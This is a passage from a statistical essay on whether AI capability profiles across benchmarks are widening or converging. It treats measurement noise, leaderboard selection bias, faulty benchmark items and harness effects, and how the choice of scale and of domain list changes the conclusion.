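On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, provided both variances divide by $n-1$. Dividing by $n$ instead multiplies the noise term by $(n-1)/n$, which is three quarters for four domains.

For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score $p$ on $N$ questions as

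$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The noise therefore depends mainly on the number of questions in the benchmark. The table gives the standard error at a score of 50%, where it is largest. The question count for MMLU comes from *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), and the count for FrontierMath's hardest tier comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 50%, in points | Average gap between the best and worst of four equal domains, in points |
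|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | 43 | 7.6 | 15.7 |

Four equally strong domains, each tested with 43 questions, would show a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, all of it noise. (Epoch AI scores models on the 41 private problems of Tier 4, which raises the standard error to 7.8.)

Moving from large benchmarks to small ones can therefore make the spread appear to widen. If the true standard deviation across domains stays at 5 points, the observed figure would be about 5.0 with 14,000 questions per domain and about 9.1 with 43. Benchmarks that replace saturated ones are often much shorter, because mathematicians need far longer to write a research-level problem than a school question. Moving from small benchmarks to large ones produces the false convergence that Friedman warned about.

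Miller's formula assumes that questions are unrelated, but many are related. The reading test DROP, for example, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for these shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points in Miller's data, so DROP was about as precise as a test of 1,000 unrelated questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same school mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

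Asking each question several times removes only part of the noise. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds. With 43 questions, a standard error of 4.4 points would remain even with unlimited repeats, because the questions are only a sample of those the benchmark could have included.

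Using the same questions at two dates makes it easier to measure progress within a domain. If a short benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, they lower both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the standard error of the gain on 43 questions, with scores near 50%, is 7.6 points, compared with 10.8 if the errors were independent. Comparisons between domains don't benefit from this cancellation, because each domain has its own questions.

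### Subtracting the noise

The identity suggests a correction. One estimates the true variance by subtracting the mean squared standard error from the observed variance, and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

$$\hat{S}_\theta^2 = \max\Big(0,\; S^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2\Big)$$

The standard errors must be on the same scale as the scores. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a standard error of 7.6 points is 0.38 in human z-scores.

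Suppose a system solves 27, 25, 22 and 18 of the 43 questions in four domains.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Scores | 62.8%, 58.1%, 51.2%, 41.9% |
| Observed variance (standard deviation) | 82.9 (9.1 points) |
| Mean squared standard error | 56.4 |
| Corrected variance (standard deviation) | 26.5 (5.1 points) |

Noise accounts for about two thirds of the observed variance here, and the system might not be uneven at all. Meta-analysts, who pool the results of separate studies, test for this with *Cochran's Q*. As *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* sets out, the statistic adds up the squared distances from a weighted mean, each divided by its squared standard error:

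$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(x_i - \bar{x}_w)^2}{s_i^2}$$

The mean $\bar{x}_w$ gives each score the weight $1/s_i^2$. If the domains are truly equal, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, whose average is $n-1$. In the example, $Q$ is 4.5, compared with an average of 3 for equal domains. Four equal domains would produce a value at least this high about 22% of the time, so the scores are weak evidence of unevenness. A related statistic, $I^2$, is the share of the variation that exceeds chance. *Interpretation of 10 years of Alzheimer’s disease genetic findings* gives it as $(Q - (n-1))/Q$, with a minimum of zero. In the example, it is 33%.

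A high $p$-value doesn't show that the domains are equal. *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* calls the test "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies, and says that researchers usually accept a 10% significance level. Even at that level, if four domains had true scores near 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test would detect this spread only about 22% of the time with 43 questions per domain and 64% with 198.

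The corrected estimate is also rough. For four equal domains it is exactly zero about 61% of the time and otherwise positive, so its average is above zero even though there is no true spread. The correction works better with many domains or long tests, as in *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 language models play 50 computer-generated betting games in over 40,000 matches. *GENSTRAT* measured how far each model's strength in each game departed from what its overall strength would predict. The observed variance of these departures was 0.48, of which the paper attributed 0.22 to noise, leaving 0.26.

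### Noise near the ceiling

On the log-odds scale, the standard error is approximately

$$s_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N p (1-p)}}$$

The noise in log-odds therefore grows near the ceiling, which can make lagging domains appear to catch up in convergence tests when they haven't. This noise also affects the spread, as the table shows for four equally strong domains with 43 questions each.

| True score in all four domains | Spread from noise, in points | Spread from noise, in log-odds |
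|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 3.3 | 0.70 |

If true accuracy in all four domains rose together from 50% to 95%, noise alone would narrow the measured spread in percentage points and more than double it in log-odds. An analyst who chose log-odds to avoid compression near the ceiling would report growing jaggedness even though the domains had equal true accuracy throughout.

The formula becomes unreliable with so few failures. A system with a true success rate of 95% has an 11% chance of solving all 43 questions, which gives infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half a question to both the successes and the failures. Even then, going from 42 correct answers to 43 adds 1.1 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 75%. For domains near the ceiling, the only real solution is a longer or harder benchmark.

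### The best of many models

The errors discussed so far average zero, but a frontier score tends to be too high because picking the highest-scoring system also tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose ten equally good models each have a true score of 50%. The highest of ten independent errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the frontier score would be about 12 points too high with 43 questions, 5.5 with 198 and 0.6 with 14,000. Two equally strong domains with 43 and 14,000 questions would appear about 11 points apart.

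Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the firm that wins an oil lease is often the one that most overestimated how much oil was there. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces the idea from those auctions to model leaderboards and points out that the bias remains even if researchers test a fixed set of models once, on questions the models have never seen.

Developers make the effect stronger when they test several versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, and found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. That is four times the range of scores among four companies' top models in March 2026. In experiments on the real leaderboard, submitting several identical models could also produce a gain. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before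 one release, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

Twelve points is too high for most real cases, since it assumes the models' errors are independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* points out that variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If the errors correlate at $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 12 points to about 8. The bias also nearly vanishes when one model is far ahead of the rest, since noise then doesn't determine which model scores highest.

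Close races are common, however. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same paper found that only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were large enough to stand out from noise. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed another comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant, so most were. How much selection inflates a domain's frontier score therefore depends on the number of comparable models in that domain as well as the number of questions.

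Subtracting the mean squared standard error does not remove this bias and can even make the estimate worse. On 43 questions, the score of the best of ten equally able models varies by only about 4.5 points from one test to another, so subtracting the square of the 7.6-point standard error removes too much variance and leaves the 12 points of bias. A cleaner approach is to pick the leading model on one half of the questions and report its score on the other half. Shadarevian and colleagues do this in their simulations, choosing the best move on half of the data and measuring its value on the rest. The resulting score is noisier, because using half the questions makes the standard error 1.4 times as large.

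### Errors that more questions do not cure

Longer tests reduce random error but not systematic error, such as a wrong answer key or a test set-up that holds a system back. With a fixed error $b_i$ in each domain, the score becomes

$$x_i = \theta_i + b_i + e_i$$

and only $e_i$ shrinks as the benchmark grows. Suppose four domains are equally strong, and the set-up adds 10 points in two of them and removes 10 points in the other two. The standard deviation would be 11.5 points however many questions each benchmark had, and the noise correction would leave it almost unchanged.

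Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the institute found two faulty FrontierMath problems that had affected scores, one because of the grading program and the other because of the problem's wording. In May, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty.

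If no system could have got credit on those 19 problems, a perfect system would have scored 62%. A system with a true score of 90% would have scored 56%, and so would have looked 34 points worse at research mathematics than in an equally strong domain with a sound benchmark. Such errors can be hard to see on a leaderboard because they lower every model's score. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, the correction generally raised scores but left the rankings broadly intact. The faulty items would therefore have distorted comparisons of mathematics with other domains much more than comparisons of models.

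The test set-up can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results, published on the same day, for the same model on the same interactive puzzles. The two tests used different *harnesses*, the software that connects the model to the test. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

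| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the frontier score in another domain were 80%, the score on these puzzles would be 17 points lower with the first harness and 20 points higher with the second. The effort setting also changes the score a lot with one harness and hardly at all with the other. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public puzzles when OpenAI's testers turned on two such features.

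ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other to show what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Either works for a capability profile, but an analyst who uses a tailored harness in one domain and a plain one in another will also measure the difference between harnesses. This is hard to avoid with published scores. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from outside sources generally came from different harnesses for different models, even on a single benchmark.

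The error caused by a question's wording lies between random and systematic error. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), 21 models answered the same questions in several wordings. Of the school mathematics problems (GSM8K) that the median model failed in the original wording, it solved 64% in at least one other wording. Of those it solved in the original wording, it failed 18% in at least one other. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the outcome depended on the wording for 55% of the questions. The original wording did not consistently help or hurt the models, though, so most of this error should average out over a long test.

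### How reliable measured profiles are

Measuring a profile twice can show how much of it is noise. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 language models answer up to 1,500 MMLU questions in six subject groups and state their confidence in each answer. His measure is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. He repeatedly split the questions into random halves, computed every model's results on each half and correlated the two sets of results.

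| What the two halves measured | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.87 |
| Profile across six subject groups | 0.16 (median) |

Models that did well overall on one half did well on the other, but the shape of a model's profile on one half only weakly predicted its shape on the other. The full test has twice as many questions as each half, so it is more reliable than 0.16 suggests. The *Spearman–Brown formula*, $\rho = 2r/(1+r)$, adjusts for this and gives 0.27 for the full profiles. If 0.27 is roughly the share of the variance in a profile that is real, the measured spread is almost twice the true one. Under the general version of the formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 times as many questions.

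Unreliable profiles are also hard to compare. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the formula for how noise weakens a correlation between two measurements with reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

At a reliability of 0.27, two models with identical true profiles would show a correlation of only 0.27.

These results concern confidence, and accuracy profiles are probably more reliable. Cacioli's measure depends on comparing correct answers with wrong ones, and the typical model made only about 20 errors in a group of 250 questions. Accuracy uses every answer. At a score of 88%, its standard error on 250 questions is 2.1 points, whereas the models' average accuracy ranged from 82.8% in applied and professional subjects to 92.2% in the humanities. Confidence results were also more reliable when averaged over models, with applied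 and professional subjects ranking first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions. A pattern shared by many models can therefore be reliable even when a single model's profile is not.

Cacioli's first version also shows how a set-up error can create a profile. It described GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as an anomaly. The program that read the answers had filled in a confidence of 50 for the 980 of the model's 1,500 answers where it could not find one. After he excluded those values, the model's overall score rose from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.80.

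Shadarevian and colleagues put intervals on unevenness itself. Their *local jaggedness* measures how much a model's strength jumps between games that are similar in five properties, such as the size of the game and the need to plan ahead. For each game, they predict the model's strength from its results on the other 49 and take the difference, $r(g)$. They then subtract the noise:

$$J = \sqrt{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{var}_g\, r(g) - \mathrm{mean}_g\, \mathrm{se}(g)^2\big)}$$

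To get a 95% interval, they drew 500 random samples of the games with replacement and recomputed $J$ for each.

| Model | Local jaggedness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.11 | 0.00 to 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.08 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player, is clearly the most uneven. The frontier models' intervals overlap, and GPT-6 Astra's includes zero, partly because the model met only one opponent in most games. The formula has a floor at zero, so Claude Fable 5.1's zero does not mean that the model is perfectly even.

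Shadarevian and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. Independent jumps of size 0.20 gave an estimate of 0.20, but a model with no variation still got 0.03, because the floor removes negative estimates and keeps positive ones. The estimates varied by about 0.04 from one simulated tournament to the next. A difference between two such estimates varies by about 0.06, so it must exceed roughly 0.11 to be significant at the 5% level. They likewise conclude that they cannot resolve differences below about 0.1. A fall from 0.12 to 0.05 between two generations of a model would therefore not show that it had become smoother, even with 50 games and thousands of matches for each estimate.

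## The same scores since 2020 under each normalization

The invented cases each isolate one effect, but real scores combine them. Four benchmarks have scores going back to 2020 or 2021: MMLU for knowledge, MATH for competition mathematics, HumanEval for code and ARC-AGI-1 for abstract puzzles. We can use these scores to calculate the spread on each scale for the same systems at the same dates.

### Four benchmarks with long records

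In December 2021, DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). In July 2021, OpenAI's Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The best ARC-AGI-1 score, about 20%, came from the winner of a 2020 contest, whose program searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

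The end-of-2023 scores on the three text benchmarks are for the November version of GPT-4 Turbo and come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test programs with a table of results. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the record on ARC-AGI-1 was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. OpenAI stopped updating the *simple-evals* table in July 2025, and the last column uses its best text scores. The last puzzle score is the 75% that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3 Pro in the worked example of its jaggedness index.

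| Benchmark | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0% (Gopher) | 84.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 93.3% (o3) |
| MATH | no score | 64.3% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 98.2% (o4-mini) |
| HumanEval | 37.7% (Codex-S) | 83.7% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 99.3% (o4-mini) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (contest winner) | about 34% (contest record) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Hardly any row compares scores obtained in the same way. Gopher was given five worked examples before each MMLU question, while OpenAI's later models were given none and reasoned step by step. Ho and colleagues relied on outside scores with mixed set-ups for some benchmarks, including MMLU, and Stanford HAI estimates the effect of prompt wording on MMLU scores at 4–5%. From o1 onwards, OpenAI replaced MATH with MATH-500, a newer set of the same kind of problems.

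The first two ARC scores come from contest entries on a private set of puzzles, and the third from a general commercial model. On the private set, the best contest result was 55.5% in November 2024, as *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives 53.5% for the same contest, because the team with the higher score did not publish its code.)

The 2023 text scores may also understate the true frontier, since OpenAI's table covers few models from other companies. The 2023 scores all come from one model, whereas the 2025 scores come from two. At its highest effort setting, o3 led on MMLU but solved only 88.4% of HumanEval, so its scores on the three text benchmarks span 9.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the frontier.

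### Two periods, several verdicts

The next table covers three benchmarks for the first period, because only those have scores at both dates, and all four for the second. "Range" means the best converted score minus the worst, except in the last row.

| Measure of spread | End of 2021 to end of 2023 (three benchmarks) | Spread | End of 2023 to 2025 (four benchmarks) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
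| Range, points | 40.0 → 50.7 | wider | 50.7 → 24.3 | narrower |
| Standard deviation, points | 16.4 → 23.7 | wider | 20.5 → 9.8 | narrower |
| Range, log-odds | 1.79 → 2.37 | wider | 2.37 → 3.86 | wider |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 0.73 → 1.10 | wider | 0.96 → 1.45 | wider |
| Range, log error rate | 0.69 → 1.46 | wider | 1.46 → 3.58 | wider |
| Standard deviation, log error rate | 0.29 → 0.67 | wider | 0.60 → 1.35 | wider |
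| Best score as a multiple of the worst | 3.0 → 2.5 | narrower | 2.5 → 1.3 | narrower |

In the first period the spread widened on all three main scales. Knowledge and code scores rose quickly, while puzzle scores gained 14 points in about three years. In the second period the range halved in points but grew by more than half in log-odds, as the reversal theorem allows.

The first conclusion could change if MATH had a 2021 score. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) said that even 40% would be impressive for a machine-learning model, so the best score at the time was presumably well below that. If it was below 9.3%, the 2021 range would exceed 50.7 points and the spread would have narrowed in points. If it was below about 12%, the spread would have narrowed in log-odds. In either case, the range in log error rates would still have widened.

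The result for the second period depends on how old the ARC-AGI-1 score is. The best systems now reach about 95% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor that is harder for AI, so the frontier on ARC-AGI-1 has almost certainly moved far beyond 75%. If it has reached 98%, the four scores span only 6.0 points. The range in log-odds would then be 2.32, slightly below its 2023 value, so the spread would have narrowed on that scale. This happens once the ARC-AGI-1 score passes 93%. On the log error rate, the range would be 2.26, still wider than in 2023. Using the contest record of 55.5% instead of 75% doesn't change whether the spread widened or narrowed on any scale in the second period.

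### When each benchmark passed 50%

A comparison of dates avoids the question of how far apart two scores are. The sources give only an interval for each crossing.

| Benchmark | Last known date below 50% | First known date above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 (48.9%) | December 2021 (60.0%) |
| MATH | March 2021 (presumably below 40%) | November 2023 (64.3%) |
| HumanEval | July 2021 (37.7%) | November 2023 (83.7%) |
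| ARC-AGI-1 | early 2024 (about 34%) | November 2024 (55.5%) |

The 48.9% is the score of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that beat the much larger GPT-3 when Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The crossings on MMLU and ARC-AGI-1 are at least two years and at most a little over four years apart.

That interval depends on what 50% means. MMLU offers four answers to each question, so a system that guesses scores 25%, while guessing gains almost nothing on the other three tests. A corrected score counts only the share of the distance from 25% to 100% that a system has covered. Gopher's 60.0% then becomes 46.7%, and the date MMLU crosses 50% moves from 2020 or 2021 to some time between December 2021 and November 2023. The gap between MMLU and the puzzles could then be a few months or almost three years. The correction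 doesn't change the result for the first period in points, as the range still grows, from 26.7 to 49.7.

### Why human z-scores drop out

Calculating a spread in human z-scores requires a human mean and standard deviation for at least two of the benchmarks. Only ARC-AGI-1 has published figures for both, and its standard deviation is taken across puzzles instead of people. Hendrycks and colleagues give two human averages for MMLU, 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and an estimated 89.8% for experts, but no standard deviation. For MATH, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 of 20 problems right in a trial.

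The ratio to a human baseline needs only the averages, so it can be calculated for MMLU and ARC-AGI-1. The people in the ARC sample were also crowd workers, and they averaged 64.2%.

| Frontier score as a share of the human average | End of 2021 | End of 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers | 31% | 53% | 117% |
| MMLU, crowd workers | 174% | 246% | 270% |
| MMLU, experts | 67% | 94% | 104% |
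| Gap, crowd workers for both | 143 | 193 | 154 |
| Gap, experts for MMLU | 36 | 41 | 13, with the puzzles ahead |

The spread widens and then narrows in both versions, as the range in points does. The leading domain in 2025 differs between them because crowd workers score only a little above chance on MMLU, so a system can easily score more than twice as high as they do.

### Benchmarks that began near zero

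Scores on newer benchmarks start much lower. In 2025 the best systems scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) and 13% on Humanity's Last Exam, which Stanford HAI describes as built to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. By September 2026 the best scores were about 95%, 98% and 61%. The figures are approximate and the set-ups differ. For instance, the 5% is for the original Tier 4 problems and the 98% is for the corrected set. If no system got credit for the 19 faulty problems among the original 50, the 5% becomes about 8% of the sound ones, which leaves the range unchanged.

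| Measure of spread | 2025 | September 2026 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, points | 10 | 37 | wider |
| Standard deviation, points | 4.3 | 16.8 | wider |
| Range, log-odds | 1.58 | 3.44 | wider |
| Range, log error rate | 0.11 | 2.97 | wider |
| Best score as a multiple of the worst | 4.3 | 1.6 | narrower |

Measured in points, these three benchmarks moved apart over roughly the period in which the older four moved together. Humanity's Last Exam led in 2025 but came last in 2026, having gained 48 points while the other two gained 92 and 93. The weaker starters grew faster, as beta-convergence requires, but they finished further ahead of the leader than they had started behind it. A measure of spread doesn't show this change of order, because it is the same for a 10-point lead as for a 10-point deficit.

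The spread looks smaller when measured by the dates on which benchmarks passed 50%. All three did so between the start of 2025 and September 2026, less than two years apart, whereas at least two years separate MMLU from ARC-AGI-1 without the correction for guessing. ARC-AGI-2 probably passed 50% late in that interval. The winning entry in a contest that closed in November 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a new record on the private set.

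### Where each benchmark is in its life

The two sets give opposite results in percentage points largely because models had nearly saturated the older benchmarks and had only begun to make progress on the newer ones. Percentages compress differences at both ends of the scale. A small gain in log-odds raises the success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and that factor is 0.25 at a score of 50% but 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

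If two domains improve steadily and stay a fixed distance $d$ apart in log-odds, the gap between them in points is

$$G(x) = \sigma(x) - \sigma(x-d)$$

where $x$ is the leader's log-odds and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gap grows as long as the leader is closer to 50% than the laggard, because the leader's gains are then worth more points. It is largest when $x = d/2$, where the two scores add up to 100%, and its value there is $\tanh(d/4)$. After that it shrinks. The table follows two domains that always stay 2 units apart.

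| Stage | Leader | Laggard | Gap in points | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of error rates | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 0.7% | 4.3 | 7.1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| Middle | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Late | 99% | 93% | 5.9 | 1.06 | 6.9 | 2 |

Over this life cycle, the gap in points widens tenfold and then closes. The ratio of success rates falls throughout and the ratio of error rates rises throughout, even though neither domain gains on the other in log-odds. That is why, in the real data above, the best score as a multiple of the worst fell in every period and the range in log error rates rose in every period.

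The sum of the best and worst scores shows roughly where a set lies on the scale. For the older benchmarks, it rose from 80 in 2021 to 119 in 2023 and 174 in 2025, so the range in points should have been near its peak around 2023 and shrinking by 2025. For the newer set, it rose from 16 to 159. The scale accounts for much of the contrast, but not all of it, since the range in log-odds also changed.

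Score gaps between pairs of models are compressed in the same way. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options instead of four.

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so anyone tracking the spread for longer has to replace them. An analyst who used the older set for 2023 and the newer set from 2025 would report that the range fell from 50.7 points to 10 and then rose to 37. The fall would come entirely from replacing benchmarks that were partway to saturation with newly released ones.

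### Which domains are on the list

How the material is divided into domains can affect the spread as much as the scale does. In 2020 GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU. Across the test's four broad groups, its scores ran from 36.7% in science and mathematics to 50.4% in the social sciences, a range of 13.7 points. Across all 57 subjects, they ran from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy, a range of 43 points. Some of the extra range is noise, because the smallest subjects have only 100 questions each, but the rest reflects differences between subjects that the single MMLU score averages out.

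Dropping a domain can reverse the trend on every main scale. In the first period, the spread widened on all three scales with the puzzles included. Without them, only MMLU and HumanEval remain, and the gap between them shrank from 22.3 points to 1.0, from 0.91 to 0.08 in log-odds, and from 0.44 to 0.06 in log error rate.

In the second period, dropping the puzzles does not at first seem to change the direction of any trend. The range across MMLU, MATH and HumanEval falls from 20.4 points to 6.0 and rises in log-odds from 1.12 to 2.32. However, MMLU now has the lowest score of the three, 93.3%, which is close to the 94% at which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* estimates that scores level off. If 94% is the most that any system can score, perhaps because of faulty questions, then 93.3% is 99.3% of the attainable score. If MMLU is rescaled this way at both dates, the log-odds range falls from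 1.62 to 0.96, and the range in log error rates also falls. Faulty questions on one benchmark could therefore determine whether the spread between knowledge, mathematics and code grew or shrank on these two scales.

A table by Epoch AI gives another check, using a different list of domains. It covers five benchmarks and models released up to September 2025. The best scores by release date were as follows.

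| Benchmark | Domain | Models released by the end of 2024 | Models released by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 77% | 87% |
| Aider Polyglot | programming | 61.7% | 84.9% |
| SimpleBench | common sense | 42% | 62% |
| VPCT | visual physics | 40% | 66% |
| FrontierMath | research mathematics | 9% | 25% |

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath itself and took the other three scores from outside leaderboards. The range of these scores depends on which benchmarks are included.

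| List | Range in points | Range in log-odds | Range in log error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 68 → 62, narrower | 3.52 → 3.00, narrower | 1.38 → 1.75, wider |
| Without FrontierMath | 37 → 25, narrower | 1.61 → 1.41, narrower | 0.96 → 1.07, wider |
| Without GPQA Diamond | 53 → 60, wider | 2.79 → 2.83, wider | 0.87 → 1.60, wider |

Leaving out research mathematics, the weakest domain, cuts the range at the first date by almost half but doesn't change whether the spread widens or narrows on any scale. Leaving out science, the strongest, makes the spread widen on all three scales, though only very slightly in log-odds. Science had little room left to gain points and rose by 10, while programming, the next strongest, rose by 23. With science included, the top of the range barely moves and the weaker domains get closer to it.

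An analyst could weight the three mathematics benchmarks in several ways. FrontierMath is the only one in that list, but by the end of 2024 frontier models had reached 96.4% on MATH and 91.6% on MGSM, a set of school problems in many languages, according to OpenAI's table. By July 2025 the best scores in that table were 98.2% and 93.7%.

| Treatment of mathematics | Standard deviation, end of 2024 | Standard deviation, September 2025 | Change |
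|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath alone | 22.9 | 22.3 | −0.6 |
| School, competition and research mathematics as three domains | 29.1 | 23.5 | −5.6 |
| The same three, sharing the weight of one domain | 22.9 | 18.0 | −4.9 |
| One domain, scored by the average of the three | 14.2 | 10.0 | −4.2 |

The spread narrows in every row, but the fall in the first row is too small to be meaningful, and the others are several times larger. The starting spread varies by a factor of two across rows. The spread is higher when research and school mathematics are scored separately than when they are averaged, because they lie at opposite ends of the profile. No statistical rule can determine which treatment to use, because the choice depends on the question. For someone who needs a system to do research mathematics, near-perfect marks on school problems are of little use, so the first row is the relevant one.

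Researchers routinely make this choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) merges competition problems and FrontierMath into one mathematics index rather than splitting the subject. It found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures: that index, Epoch's general index and METR's time horizons. It warns that these three focus on programming and mathematics, the domains that reinforcement learning has favoured. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A list of domains drawn mostly from programming and mathematics would leave out many of those most likely to be falling behind.
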